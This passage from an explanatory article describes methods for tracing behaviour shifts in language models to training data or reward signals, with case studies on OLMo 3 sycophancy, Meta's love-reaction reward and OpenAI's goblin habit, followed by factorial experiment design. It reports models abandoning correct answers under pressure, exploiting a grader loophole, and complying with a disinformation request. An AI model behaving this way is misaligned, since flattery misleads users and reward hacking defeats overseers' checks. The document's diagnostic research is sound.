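| None (SFT checkpoint) | 12.5% |
| GPT-judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| Delta learning pairs only | 38.1% |
| Full dataset | 31.6% |

The delta learning pairs alone produce more than the whole rise. The two halves also seem to interact, since the GPT-judged pairs add 8.6 points on their own, yet the full dataset scores 6.5 points below the delta learning pairs alone. Perhaps the varied GPT-judged pairs weaken the effect of the delta learning pairs. The comparison isn't clean, because the full dataset also includes the longer conversations and gives the model more training. Seed noise could also explain part of the difference, because the published margins of error cover only the test questions.

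The effect also appeared in Tülu 3. Its own preference data, which came from a varied pool of models, lowered its rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues kept Tülu's prompts but had the two Qwen models write the responses, the rate rose to 27.0%, which shows that the rise doesn't depend on OLMo 3's prompts. The full OLMo 3 dataset raised the rate to 28.6%. This was an increase of 17.2 points, compared with 19.1 for OLMo 3, so the starting checkpoint made little difference in this case.

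Blank and colleagues then varied the teachers, the models that write the responses. They generated new responses to the delta learning prompts with nine models from three families and trained 15 more versions of OLMo 3, each on responses from a different pair of teachers. To predict how often each trained model gives in to an objection, they used ln(s_C/s_R), where s_C and s_R are the rates at which the teachers of the chosen and rejected responses give in. This log ratio explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

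The ratio between the rates at which the chosen and rejected models give in can matter more than how high those rates are. Qwen3-32B gives in only 13.6% of the time, but that is about 22 times the rate for Qwen3-0.6B, and training with the 32B model's responses as chosen and the 0.6B model's as rejected produced a model that gives in 38.1% of the time. Training with chosen responses from OLMo 2 7B, which gives in 46.4% of the time, and rejected responses from OLMo 2 32B, at 27.1%, produced a rate of only 17.9%.

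Larger teachers were usually more sycophantic, so the difference in ability could also explain the correlation. Two sets of teachers help separate these explanations, because in each the smaller model was more sycophantic. With the OLMo 2 teachers, the trained model gave in more often when the smaller teacher wrote the chosen responses (17.9%) than when the larger one did (11.9%), as the sycophancy ratio predicts. With Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, the result was reversed. The teachers' own rates were close, at 6.7% and 5.3%, but the trained model gave in 6.6% of the time when the smaller teacher wrote the chosen responses and 24.5% when the larger one did. Some difference between stronger and weaker teachers other than their sycophancy must therefore also make the trained model give in more.

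### How the data and the objective act together

The most striking result came from swapping the labels in the delta learning pairs, so that Qwen3-0.6B's responses were marked as better. With the original labels, OLMo 3 gave in to objections 35% of the time according to the paper's main text, or 38.1% according to its full results. With the swapped labels, it gave in 0.6% of the time, below the SFT checkpoint's 12.5%. Both models trained on the same text, so the swap is a good test of whether the labels caused the shift. It is a poor way to fix the shift, though, because it damaged the model in other ways. MMLU accuracy fell from 56.3% to 39.3%, partly because the model started giving long answers that ran past the length limit.

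The training objective also affected the rate. When the researchers trained the SFT checkpoint to imitate the chosen responses from the full dataset, without comparing them to the rejected ones, the rate rose only to 21.3%. This increase was less than half of DPO's, even though the learning rate was five times as high. Six other methods that learn from the contrast between better and worse responses all produced rates above 32%. One of those rates is hard to interpret because the model trained with that method gave unreadable answers about half the time.

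A short derivation shows why the contrast matters. Suppose teacher C writes every chosen response and teacher R every rejected one. Given two responses to the same prompt, one from each teacher, the probability that C wrote y₁ is:

P = p_C(y₁)p_R(y₂) / [p_C(y₁)p_R(y₂) + p_R(y₁)p_C(y₂)]

Here p_C and p_R are the probabilities that each teacher would write a given response. Dividing the top and bottom by the first product gives:

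P = 1 / (1 + e^−(g(y₁) − g(y₂))), where g(y) = ln[p_C(y)/p_R(y)]

DPO fits a formula of the same shape, except that it scores each response by β ln[p(y)/p₀(y)], where p is the model in training, p₀ is the SFT checkpoint and β controls how far the model moves. The fit is perfect when the two scores agree up to a constant:

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) [p_C(y)/p_R(y)]^(1/β)

The trained model therefore moves towards whatever C writes more often than R, even if C writes it rarely. Imitation can't amplify a difference in this way because its objective doesn't include p_R. Swapping the labels inverts the fraction, so under the same objective the labels determine the direction of the shift. With the same data, the objective determines how strongly the difference between the teachers counts. Attributing the shift to the data alone or to DPO alone is incomplete.

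However, the formula describes responses to the training prompts, which contain almost no objections to correct answers. Only 4% of the dataset consists of multi-turn conversations, and a search found just 11 examples in which the user corrected a fact, none of which rewarded giving in. An AI judge also found agreement with the user's stated position slightly more often in rejected responses (6.41%) than in chosen ones (5.93%). When only one of the two responses endorsed a user's false claim, that response was chosen just 10.6% of the time. A reviewer reading this dataset would probably expect it to reduce sycophancy. The model must have generalised from other differences between the teachers, which Blank and colleagues don't identify.

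This is a problem for methods that look for sycophancy in each dataset without retraining. Yang and colleagues found a direction in the models' internal activity that separates answers agreeing with the user from answers that don't, then scored samples of the training data by how strongly they activated it. SFT and preference data had broadly similar average scores, but OLMo 3 was trained on about 17 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family all came from SFT. Yang and colleagues call these scores suggestive, not proof of a cause. OLMo 3's highest-scoring dataset consists of maths problems about invented people, and it is hard to see why they would teach sycophancy. Strengthening the direction in OLMo 3 also barely increased its sycophancy. Averaging over each dataset also misses the contrast between chosen and rejected responses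 in preference pairs, although a separate comparison found higher scores for chosen responses in all three families.

### Ranking individual examples

If a few thousand training examples caused a shift, a developer could delete them and keep the rest. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) describes a way to find them. Its test case was a problem that arose when OLMo 2 7B was trained with DPO. The SFT checkpoint refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. The DPO checkpoint also refused, but complied 95% of the time when the request included a 50-word limit.

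The method uses activations, the lists of numbers that a layer of the network produces as it processes text. Let a(y) be the average activation over response y, with the SFT checkpoint always doing the processing. The researchers collected 150 prompts on which the SFT checkpoint refused and the DPO checkpoint complied, and averaged the difference between the two responses:

b = average of [a(DPO response) − a(SFT response)]

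They computed a similar difference for each pair i in the preference data:

dᵢ = a(chosen response) − a(rejected response)

The score for a pair is the cosine similarity between the two vectors, b·dᵢ / (|b||dᵢ|), which ranges from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (same direction). A high score means the difference between the chosen and rejected responses resembles the change in behaviour. In the five highest-scoring pairs, the chosen response complied with an offensive or explicit request and the rejected one refused. In the five lowest-scoring pairs, the chosen response refused such a request and the rejected one complied.

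Resemblance doesn't show that a pair caused anything, so the researchers also edited the data and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. Removing the 30,000 pairs that the activation method scored highest, about 8% of the dataset, reduced harmful responses by 63% on 120 prompts from real users. It did not noticeably hurt performance in maths or instruction following. Removing the same number of pairs using rankings from an AI judge or a method based on training gradients reduced harmful responses less, although both rankings did better than the activation method when the researchers removed the fewest pairs. The activation method cost about $30 for the whole dataset, compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for the judge.

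Swapping the labels of the top 30,000 pairs worked even better, reducing harmful compliance by 78% with a small loss in maths. Removing the pairs is a better measure of how much they contributed, because swapping also trains the model on the opposite behaviour. Thousands of new examples of refusal would probably reduce harmful compliance whatever had caused it, so the result doesn't show that those pairs caused 78% of the behaviour.

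A coarser edit had the largest effect. Twenty models had written the responses in the dataset, and dropping every pair that involved any of the four most suspect models cut harmful responses by 84%. If all 20 had contributed equally, this edit would remove more than a third of the data. Each ranking method picked a different set of four, so the evidence against any particular model is weak.

### Why filtering failed for sycophancy

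Blank and colleagues tried the same approach on OLMo 3's tendency to abandon correct answers. They removed the 60,000 highest-scoring pairs and retrained, but the model was about as sycophantic as before.

One possible reason is that Blank and colleagues changed the method. Goodfire had one checkpoint process both responses, so b reflected only differences between the texts. Blank and colleagues had the DPO and SFT checkpoints each process their own responses. Their vector therefore also reflects every other difference between the two networks, and it may be poor at identifying the pairs that matter.

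Other researchers at Goodfire (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) have since tested a vector from the SFT checkpoint alone in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. Using it to remove 30,000 pairs produced a statistically significant but small reduction, so the change of method is not the main reason for the failure. An AI judge labelled less than 1% of the data as sycophantic, and more of that sycophantic data was in rejected responses than in chosen ones. The words that most strongly activated the vector looked much like those for a random vector.

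Fel and colleagues also compared filtering with a lower learning rate, which makes the model learn less of everything. Filtering did no better, reducing sycophancy only to the extent that the model also learned less from the preference data. This comparison is a useful control because almost any large cut to the data will reduce a side effect of training on it.

Blank and colleagues also looked for pairs that would make the model more sycophantic. They wrote a system prompt telling the model to yield to social pressure, and scored each pair by how much this prompt favoured the chosen response over the rejected one. Under OLMo 3's normal settings, training on the top 25,000 delta learning pairs led to no more sycophancy than training on 25,000 random ones. With more aggressive settings, the difference was less than three points. The same technique did work on an older preference dataset, so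 the failure probably reflects the delta learning data rather than the technique.

Random samples of the delta learning pairs show how little data the effect needs:

| Random pairs used | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

With 75,000 pairs, the model nearly matches the official DPO checkpoint's 31.6%. Removing 60,000 pairs from the full dataset still leaves 200,000, so if most pairs carry a little of the signal, even a fairly good filter would have almost no effect.

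### When a dataset is responsible but no small part of it is

The signal is most likely spread evenly across the delta learning pairs, because several different methods failed on these data, including two that had succeeded elsewhere, and the data contain no visible examples of the behaviour. The table of random samples doesn't prove this, however. A random 75,000 of the 125,000 pairs would contain about 60% of any special group, so a few thousand harmful pairs could produce a similar pattern. The filters that failed may each have ranked the pairs badly, and a better ranking method could still find such a group.

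A developer can attribute a shift to a dataset if retraining without it, with the amount of training held constant, lowers the rate of the behavior by clearly more than seed noise. To attribute the shift to a small set of examples, the developer also has to show that removing them lowers the rate more than removing the same number at random, and more than simply training less. Harmful compliance in OLMo 2 nearly meets this standard, although 30,000 pairs is not a small set. Sycophancy in OLMo 3 doesn't meet it, even though there is strong evidence that the delta learning data as a whole is responsible.

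If no small set of examples is responsible, the developer has to change how they make or use the data. Blank and colleagues recommend choosing teachers with similar rates of sycophancy, for example by having a judge select responses from a large pool of models. This would probably help, but OLMo 3's GPT-judged pairs still raised the sycophancy rate by 8.6 points. Fel and colleagues kept the data unchanged and added a penalty during DPO that discouraged the model from relying on the sycophancy direction to learn which responses to prefer. This kept sycophancy close to the SFT level and preserved most of the model's gains on other tests. It worked on models with up to 32 billion weights.

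These methods for ranking pairs do not apply directly when the rise occurs during RL, as most of OLMo 3's increase on the opinion test did. The model writes its own responses at that stage, so there is no fixed set of chosen and rejected answers to search. Instead, the developer has to examine the scores those responses received.

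## Testing whether a reward signal caused the shift

A developer who suspects a reward signal can first use each signal to score responses with and without the trait, which requires no training. Measuring the trait in checkpoints saved during RL shows when it grew and on which prompts. The developer can then retrain with the suspect signal removed or at several weights. Retraining takes the most compute, but it is the only test that measures how much of the trait the signal produces. The earlier tests help the developer choose which signal to retrain without.

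### Scoring matched responses

For each prompt, the developer collects responses that show the trait and responses that don't, and scores them all under every reward signal. The gap for signal k is:

gₖ = (average rₖ with the trait) − (average rₖ without it)

The comparison has to be between responses to the same prompt, because a signal may score friendly chat higher than tax questions, whatever the answer. Each signal's score gap also has to be multiplied by its weight. Suppose a thumbs-up signal with a weight of 0.3 scores flattering responses 0.5 higher, while a helpfulness signal with a weight of 0.7 scores them 0.3 lower. Their contributions are +0.15 and −0.21, so the total reward slightly discourages flattery. If the developer raises the thumbs-up weight to 0.5, its contribution becomes +0.25 and the total encourages flattery, even though both signals still give the same scores.

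The simplest source of responses is the training run itself, but flattering responses may also be longer or more confident than the others. Shapira and colleagues instead generated responses with two system prompts, one telling the model to support the user's view and the other telling it to be accurate. They acknowledge that the resulting gap in reward scores may partly come from a reward model scoring an encouraging style higher. Rewriting a single response gives more closely matched pairs. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses one prompt to add a trait, such as vagueness, to a response and another to remove it, with an instruction to keep the length roughly the same. Comparing two rewritten versions also avoids mistaking a side effect of rewriting for an effect of the trait.

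Praise is a poor marker of sycophancy because some work deserves it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) therefore tests whether the model's judgement changes when the prompt no longer reveals what the user thinks. For a reward audit, this means pairing an honest verdict with one biased towards the user's view, with equal praise in both.

If nobody knows which trait to look for, the developer can search for traits that a reward signal favours. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for the scores that one reward model gave to 50 pairs of responses, then filtered the explanations with counterfactual tests. This identified six suspected biases, including preferences for redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language.

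The audit should cover every signal, including those that seem unrelated to approval. A theoretical paper, *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026), shows that sycophancy can arise even when nobody rewards agreement. In its model, a company wants its assistant to look reliable, and users check surprising answers more often than expected ones. Users therefore check answers close to their own view less often, so moving towards that view can make the assistant look more reliable.

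### When a reward gap changes the model

Shapira and colleagues derived the condition under which a reward increases agreement with a user's false claim. Let p be the share of the starting model's responses to a prompt that agree with the claim. As in the earlier formula, ideal training scales each response's probability by e^(R/β), where R is the total reward and β the price of moving away from the starting model. If m₁ is the average of e^(R/β) over agreeing responses and m₀ is its average over correcting ones, then:

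change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / [p m₁ + (1 − p)m₀]

Agreement therefore rises exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. When β is large and training moves the model only slightly, this condition reduces to a comparison of average rewards, which the audit measures.

Under stronger optimisation, a behaviour can become less common even though its average reward is higher. Suppose every agreeing response has a reward of 1, while 99% of correcting responses have a reward of 0 and the other 1% have a reward of 10. Agreement then has the higher average reward, 1 compared with 0.1. If the starting model agrees half the time, training with β = 10 raises agreement to 52%. Training with β = 1, which optimises more strongly, lowers it to about 1% because the few corrections with a reward of 10 dominate. An audit should therefore check the highest rewards as well as the average.

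The same paper traces the gap back to human ratings. If raters' choices fit the usual model for learning a reward from pairwise comparisons, the average reward gap equals the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one. Agreeing responses can win most comparisons and still have negative average log-odds. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth wins 1% of the time. Agreeing responses then win 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favours correction.

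These results assume exact optimisation and unlimited preference data, which no actual training run has.

To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. The reward models favoured correction on the rest, and a single average over all prompts could have hidden the prompts where they favoured agreement.

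The researchers then had a different model write N responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts where the audit had found a gap in favour of agreement and fell on the others. This is good evidence that the gap predicts the direction of the change, even for responses from another model. But selecting from finished responses doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't show whether behaviour learned on one kind of prompt would spread to others during RL.

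### Following the trait and retraining

Next, the developer can measure the trait at several RL checkpoints, separately for prompts where the suspect signal applied and prompts where it didn't. A rise that began before the signal came into use must have another cause. The developer also needs to repeat the audit on responses from later checkpoints, because by then the model may be writing things it rarely wrote at the start.

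An audit of a model's responses can miss the effect of a reward signal. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained small models to write lists of numbers or invented syllables, with another model as judge. They gave the judge a favourite animal and compared each run with one that started from the same weights but had a judge with a different favourite. In 17 of the 46 combinations of models and settings, the trained model's preference moved detectably towards its judge's favourite, though the shifts were small. The responses never mentioned the animals, so comparing responses with and without an animal's name would have found nothing. But a judge's preference often had no detectable effect on the model it trained, so the preference alone isn't enough to show that the judge caused a shift.

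In two of the combinations that worked, Kim and Choi also trained on a reward that kept what the two judges' scores had in common and removed only the difference between them, and the effect disappeared. This test is more precise than removing a whole reward signal, which would also remove everything else the model learns from it.

As with filtering training data, removing a whole signal may reduce the trait only because the model learns less. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained a small model with RL on coding problems whose automatic grader had a loophole. The trained model exploited the loophole in 49.8% of its responses. Adding a penalty to the same reward for drifting from the starting model reduced the rate to zero, but also removed most of the improvement in coding. A useful control is to remove a different signal of similar weight. If the trait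 falls just as much, the suspect signal probably isn't the specific cause.

Training with the suspect signal alone is also worthwhile. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) did this in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* for a reward designed to reduce sycophancy. The model answered true-or-false questions and predicted its other sampled answers to the same question. One part of the reward favored answers that were more common than predicted, and the other favored accurate predictions. With both parts, the share of answers that flipped under user pressure fell from 23% to 4%. With only the prediction part it fell less, and with only the answer part it did not fall. The answer part therefore helped only in combination with the prediction part. A leave-one-out test alone would have made the predictions appear responsible for the whole reduction.

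Each version of the reward needs to be trained with several seeds, because RL can magnify small early differences. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which a small model chose its own rewards. The 60 runs started from the same model but ended with different personalities, including a blissful one and one loyal to a political party. The prompt asking for the reward had two wordings, each used in 30 runs, but runs with the same wording also diverged. These results probably overstate the noise in a commercial training run, because an ordinary reward signal is more stable than one the changing model sets for itself.

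### Meta's love-reaction experiment

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the clearest public test of a user-feedback signal. Researchers at Meta trained three versions of an assistant with different weights on that signal. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can respond to a message with a heart, or "love reaction", and about one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million messages to predict these reactions, and used it alongside a helpfulness signal and a safety signal.

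All three versions started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on predicted love reactions was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The researchers randomly assigned users to one of the versions in a live test, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on love reactions | Love reactions in the live test | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Responses containing "bye" |
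|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness and safety results come from offline tests, and the helpfulness score is an average from a reward model. The gains in love reactions are relative, so a 28% rise means about 1.28 reactions per thousand messages instead of 1.

The assistant's tone also became more positive and bubbly, with more exclamation marks, while average response length changed by no more than 2%. Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Both versions trained on love reactions ended their responses with about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, even when the user had given no sign of leaving.

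Han and colleagues traced the goodbyes to the reward model's training data. Users often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The model learned to say goodbye before the conversation was ending. This link is much stronger evidence that the reward signal caused the shift than the rise in goodbyes alone.

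Using three weights also shows how each metric changes with the weight, which a simple comparison with and without the signal would not. Love reactions rose nearly in proportion to the weight, and helpfulness fell slightly more than proportionally. Goodbyes rose by 1.3 points at a weight of 0.1 and by only another 0.8 at 0.3. Safety violations were no more common at 0.3 than at 0.1, which could mean that even a small weight causes most of the increase, or that the increase is partly noise.

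Because the versions were otherwise trained identically, the experiment identifies the effect of the love-reaction weight in this recipe. However, the researchers describe only one model at each weight, and the statistical tests cover variation among prompts in the live test, not between training runs. The 95% interval for the 9.7% gain runs from about 0.7% to 18.7%, and is probably too narrow because the calculation treats prompts as independent although one person may send many. Seed noise is still an unlikely explanation for the main result, given the larger gain, the consistent ordering and the source of the goodbyes.

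The drop in helpfulness is harder to explain. Han and colleagues suggest, in effect, that the love-reaction signal diluted the helpfulness signal, and raising the love-reaction weight from 0 to 0.3 did reduce helpfulness's share of the total weight from 70% to 54%. Replacing the love-reaction signal with an unrelated one of the same weight would show how much of the drop comes from dilution. Each signal also had its own set of prompts, so if the baseline run skipped the love-reaction prompts, the comparison includes the effect of training on them.

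The experiment did not vary the training data, the system prompt or the weights on the other signals, so it cannot show how those changes would have affected the assistant or whether they would have made the love-reaction signal more harmful. It also did not measure sycophancy, and a cheerful assistant can still tell users they are wrong. The result makes it more plausible that the thumbs-up signal changed GPT-4o's personality in April 2025, but it cannot show how much of the flattery that signal caused.

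### OpenAI's goblin investigation

In the goblin case, OpenAI had to find the cause of a habit that was already in its released models. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The company looked more closely after a bigger increase with GPT-5.4 and found the mentions were concentrated among people using Nerdy, one of ChatGPT's selectable personalities.

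Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Compared with all other responses, the rate of mentions per response was higher by a factor of:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

This is strong evidence about where the habit was concentrated but weak evidence that a reward caused it. The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language and told the model to enjoy the world's strangeness, which might lead it to mention goblins without any special training. People who chose Nerdy may also have asked different questions. Giving the same questions to an older checkpoint, with and without the Nerdy prompt, would have distinguished these explanations from an effect of training.

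OpenAI audited its reward signals by having Codex, its programming agent, compare responses from RL training that mentioned goblins or gremlins with responses to the same task that didn't. The signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets, it gave higher scores to the responses with creature words.

This is good evidence that the signal rewarded the habit, because the comparison holds the task fixed. It is weaker evidence about how much the signal mattered, because the 76.2% counts datasets and doesn't measure how much the scores differed. OpenAI also published no figures for the other signals or the number of datasets. The responses with goblins may have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and rescoring the response would test this. The distinction matters less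 for explaining the rise, because in the formula above, training makes a trait more common whenever it goes along with higher rewards, even if the trait itself doesn't earn them.

OpenAI then tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, although the company applied the Nerdy reward only with that prompt. It concluded that the increase had spread from responses with the prompt to responses without it. This is moderate evidence, since another signal or dataset that affected all responses could also have raised both rates together.

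Later experiments confirm that a habit trained under one system prompt can spread to others. Zhao and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to make small models mention goblins, training under one of 15 system prompts. When they trained Qwen3-4B with "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 56% of its answers under that prompt and 39% under others. With some of the other training prompts, the habit spread much less. In their RL experiment, the model trained under a programmer prompt exploited the grader's loophole just as readily under a prompt that forbade it.

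Earlier training also affected how far a habit spread. When Zhao and colleagues taught a model sycophancy under a particular system prompt, its sycophancy rate was 20.7 points higher under that prompt than under others. The difference was only 7.4 points if the model had first learned to mention goblins without a system prompt. The same training under one personality could therefore affect only that personality's conversations in one release and every conversation in another, because of an unrelated change.

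OpenAI suggests that the goblins also spread through reused data, since one model's responses can become fine-tuning examples for the next. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, and a search of its fine-tuning data found many examples containing those words. This makes the feedback loop plausible but does not show how much those examples contributed. If the loop is real, removing the reward from a later training run may leave much of the habit in place, because the model would still learn it from the fine-tuning data. A small leave-one-out effect in that run would therefore not rule out the reward as the original cause.

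OpenAI's fixes do not show whether the reward signal caused the shift either. Creature mentions fell after the company retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, but this was expected because that personality had produced two thirds of them. Retiring it changed how people used GPT-5.4 without changing the model's training. For future training, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered out data containing creature words, so any later improvement could come from either change. Its post does not report a retraining run with only the reward signal removed.

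Based on the evidence, the Nerdy reward is very likely a cause of the habit, but it is unclear how much of the habit came from the reward and how much from the reused data. To find out, one could train models from the same starting checkpoint with both, with neither, and with each alone.

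## Testing changes in combination with factorial experiments

The four training runs that would answer the goblin question make up a small factorial experiment. Such an experiment varies several components at once in planned combinations, and a full factorial runs every combination. Agricultural researchers were running factorial experiments by the 1840s, according to *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026). In *The Design of Experiments* (1935), the statistician Ronald Fisher argued that experimenters usually have no reason to think that one factor acts independently of the others, and that a single set of runs can measure the effect of every factor and the interactions between them.

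### Main effects and interactions in the invented bundle

The invented bundle of a reward signal (U), fresher data (D) and a prompt line (P) is already a full factorial, because all eight configurations have a sycophancy score. The main effect of a component is the average score with it minus the average score without it. For U, in percentage points:

(6 + 10 + 16 + 30)/4 − (3 + 4 + 5 + 7)/4 = 15.5 − 4.75 = 10.75

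The same calculation gives 5.25 for D and 8.75 for P. U's main effect is also the average of its four separate effects, which are 3 points in the old model, 6 with D on, 11 with P on and 23 with both on.

To measure the interaction between U and P, the developer compares how much U adds with P on and with P off. U adds an average of 17 points with P on (the average of 11 and 23) and 4.5 with P off (the average of 3 and 6), a difference of 12.5. Frank Yates, who worked out much of the mathematics of these experiments in the 1930s, reported half of this difference, 6.25, and many statisticians still do. On this half scale, the effect of U is the main effect plus the interaction when P is on (10.75 + 6.25 = 17) and the main effect minus the interaction when P is off (10.75 − 6.25 = 4.5). On the same scale, the interaction is 3.75 for U and D and 2.75 for D and P.

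The developer halves again to calculate the three-way interaction. The half-scale interaction between U and P is 8.5 with D on and 4 with D off, and half of the difference is 2.25. The earlier formula, which measured everything from the old model, gave 9 points for the same three-way interaction and 8 for the interaction between U and P. Both conventions are valid, but if a report doesn't name the one it uses, readers can't tell which scale its interactions are on.

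### How many runs the estimates need

With one run per configuration, each main effect is the average of four runs minus the average of the other four. If seed noise is again 2 points and other noise is negligible, its standard error is 2 × √(1/4 + 1/4), or about 1.4 points.

The developer would need 16 runs to reach the same precision by changing one component at a time, with four runs of the old model and four with each component added. The factorial needs only eight because every run contributes to every comparison. For example, the run with U and P on counts towards the "on" average for both of them and the "off" average for D. For k components, one-at-a-time testing takes (k + 1)/2 times as many runs as the factorial, or three times as many for five components.

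Each half-scale interaction also compares four runs with four, so it has the same standard error of 1.4 points:

| Effect | Half-scale estimate | Estimate divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|
| U | 10.75 | 7.6 |
| P | 8.75 | 6.2 |
| D | 5.25 | 3.7 |
| U and P | 6.25 | 4.4 |
| U and D | 3.75 | 2.7 |
| D and P | 2.75 | 1.9 |
| U, D and P | 2.25 | 1.6 |

Most people think of an interaction as the full difference between two effects, which is harder to detect than the half-scale figure suggests. The full difference is twice the half-scale figure, and its standard error is also twice as large, at 2.8 points. D's main effect of 5.25 points is 3.7 standard errors from zero. If switching on one component changed the effect of another by 5.25 points, that change would be only 1.9 standard errors from zero. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so detecting an interaction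 as reliably as a main effect of the same size takes four times as many runs, or 32 instead of eight here. A three-way interaction takes 16 times as many, so even one of 9 points would be hard to distinguish from noise in this experiment.

Eight runs are only enough to estimate the overall average and seven effects. To estimate the noise as well, the developer has to repeat at least some of the configurations.

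The metric also needs to vary enough between configurations to reveal interactions. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) describes a full factorial of three mechanisms that might let contamination spread through an AI system. All four configurations without one of the mechanisms had a contamination rate of 0%, so they couldn't show how the other two interact, and the researchers reported no interactions. A developer who tests for flattery with prompts that almost never elicit it will have the same problem.

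### Whether the average effect is the right one

In 1935, just as factorial experiments became popular, the statistician Jerzy Neyman objected that experimenters usually want the effect of a factor under particular conditions, not an average over several. He showed that a factorial experiment of ordinary size measures those separate effects poorly, and he considered interactions "practically undetectable". Yates replied that nobody had claimed the average was the same as the separate effects, and that only a factorial experiment could find an interaction. He later criticized experimenters who varied one factor and guessed at the rest.

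Neyman's objection has some force for a model update. A company deciding whether to withdraw U wants to know that doing so would reduce sycophancy by 23 points, from 30% to 7%. The main effect of 10.75 points gives equal weight to settings that the company may not intend to ship. The factorial does contain the 23-point comparison, but it rests on two runs and has a standard error of 2.8 points. If the company only needs to decide whether to withdraw U, it would do better to use its remaining runs to repeat those two configurations. Yates's argument is stronger at the start of an investigation, when nobody knows which components matter or what their effects depend on.

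Walwyn and colleagues give an example in which both kinds of number are needed. In a trial with smokers, one set of text messages aimed to make people more capable of quitting and another aimed to give them more opportunity to quit. In a simplified analysis of 1,310 participants, 41% of those who got neither set reported a month later that they had stopped smoking, compared with 43% of those who got either set alone and 31% of those who got both. Testing each set alone would have suggested that both were harmless and perhaps slightly useful. The main effect of each set is −5 percentage points, which would suggest that neither is worth sending. Only the four separate results show that the harm came from combining them.

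### Running only some of the combinations

A fractional factorial runs only a balanced selection of the combinations, and the saving comes at a price that the invented bundle can illustrate. Suppose the developer can afford only four of the eight configurations and chooses the three with a single component and the one with all three. In the table below, +1 means on and −1 means off, and the fourth column multiplies the codes for D and P:

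| Configuration | U | D | P | D × P | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 6% |
| D | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 4% |
| P | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 5% |
| U, D and P | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 30% |

The column for U is identical to the column for D × P, which measures the interaction between D and P. The apparent effect of U is (6 + 30)/2 − (4 + 5)/2 = 13.5 points, the sum of its main effect of 10.75 and the interaction of 2.75. Statisticians call this aliasing. D is aliased with the interaction between U and P, so its apparent effect is 5.25 + 6.25 = 11.5 points. P is aliased with the interaction between U and D, so its apparent effect is 8.75 + 3.75 = 12.5 points. The three components look almost equally harmful, although D's main effect is less than half of U's. Training more seeds would not help, because the estimate for U would still converge to 13.5.

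Running the other four configurations does separate U's main effect from the D × P interaction. In that half, the code for U is always the opposite of D × P, so the interaction is subtracted from U's apparent effect instead of added to it. The apparent effect is (10 + 16)/2 − (3 + 7)/2 = 8, or 10.75 − 2.75. The average of 13.5 and 8 is the main effect, 10.75, and half the difference between them is the interaction, 2.75. A developer who had run only this second half would have made a worse mistake about D. Its apparent effect there is −1, so they might have concluded that the fresher data made the model slightly less sycophantic.

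In 1961 George Box and J. Stuart Hunter classified fractional designs by resolution, which describes how badly the effects are mixed:

| Components | Configurations run | Resolution | Main effects are mixed with | Two-way interactions are mixed with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 of 8 | III | Two-way interactions | Main effects |
| 4 | 8 of 16 | IV | Three-way interactions | Each other |
| 5 | 16 of 32 | V | Four-way interactions | Three-way interactions |
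| 10 | 32 of 1,024 | IV | Three-way interactions and above | Each other |
| 10 | 128 of 1,024 | V | Four-way interactions and above | Three-way interactions and above |

Resolution III is a poor choice for a bundle whose parts all passed review separately, since an interaction is one of the main likely causes of the shift. At resolution IV, main effects are not confounded with two-way interactions, but a large two-way interaction could come from any of several pairs. A few extra runs can often identify the pair. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind on four parts of a coding agent. The researchers ran eight of the 16 combinations, then added the one that the main effects predicted would be best, because it was not among the eight.

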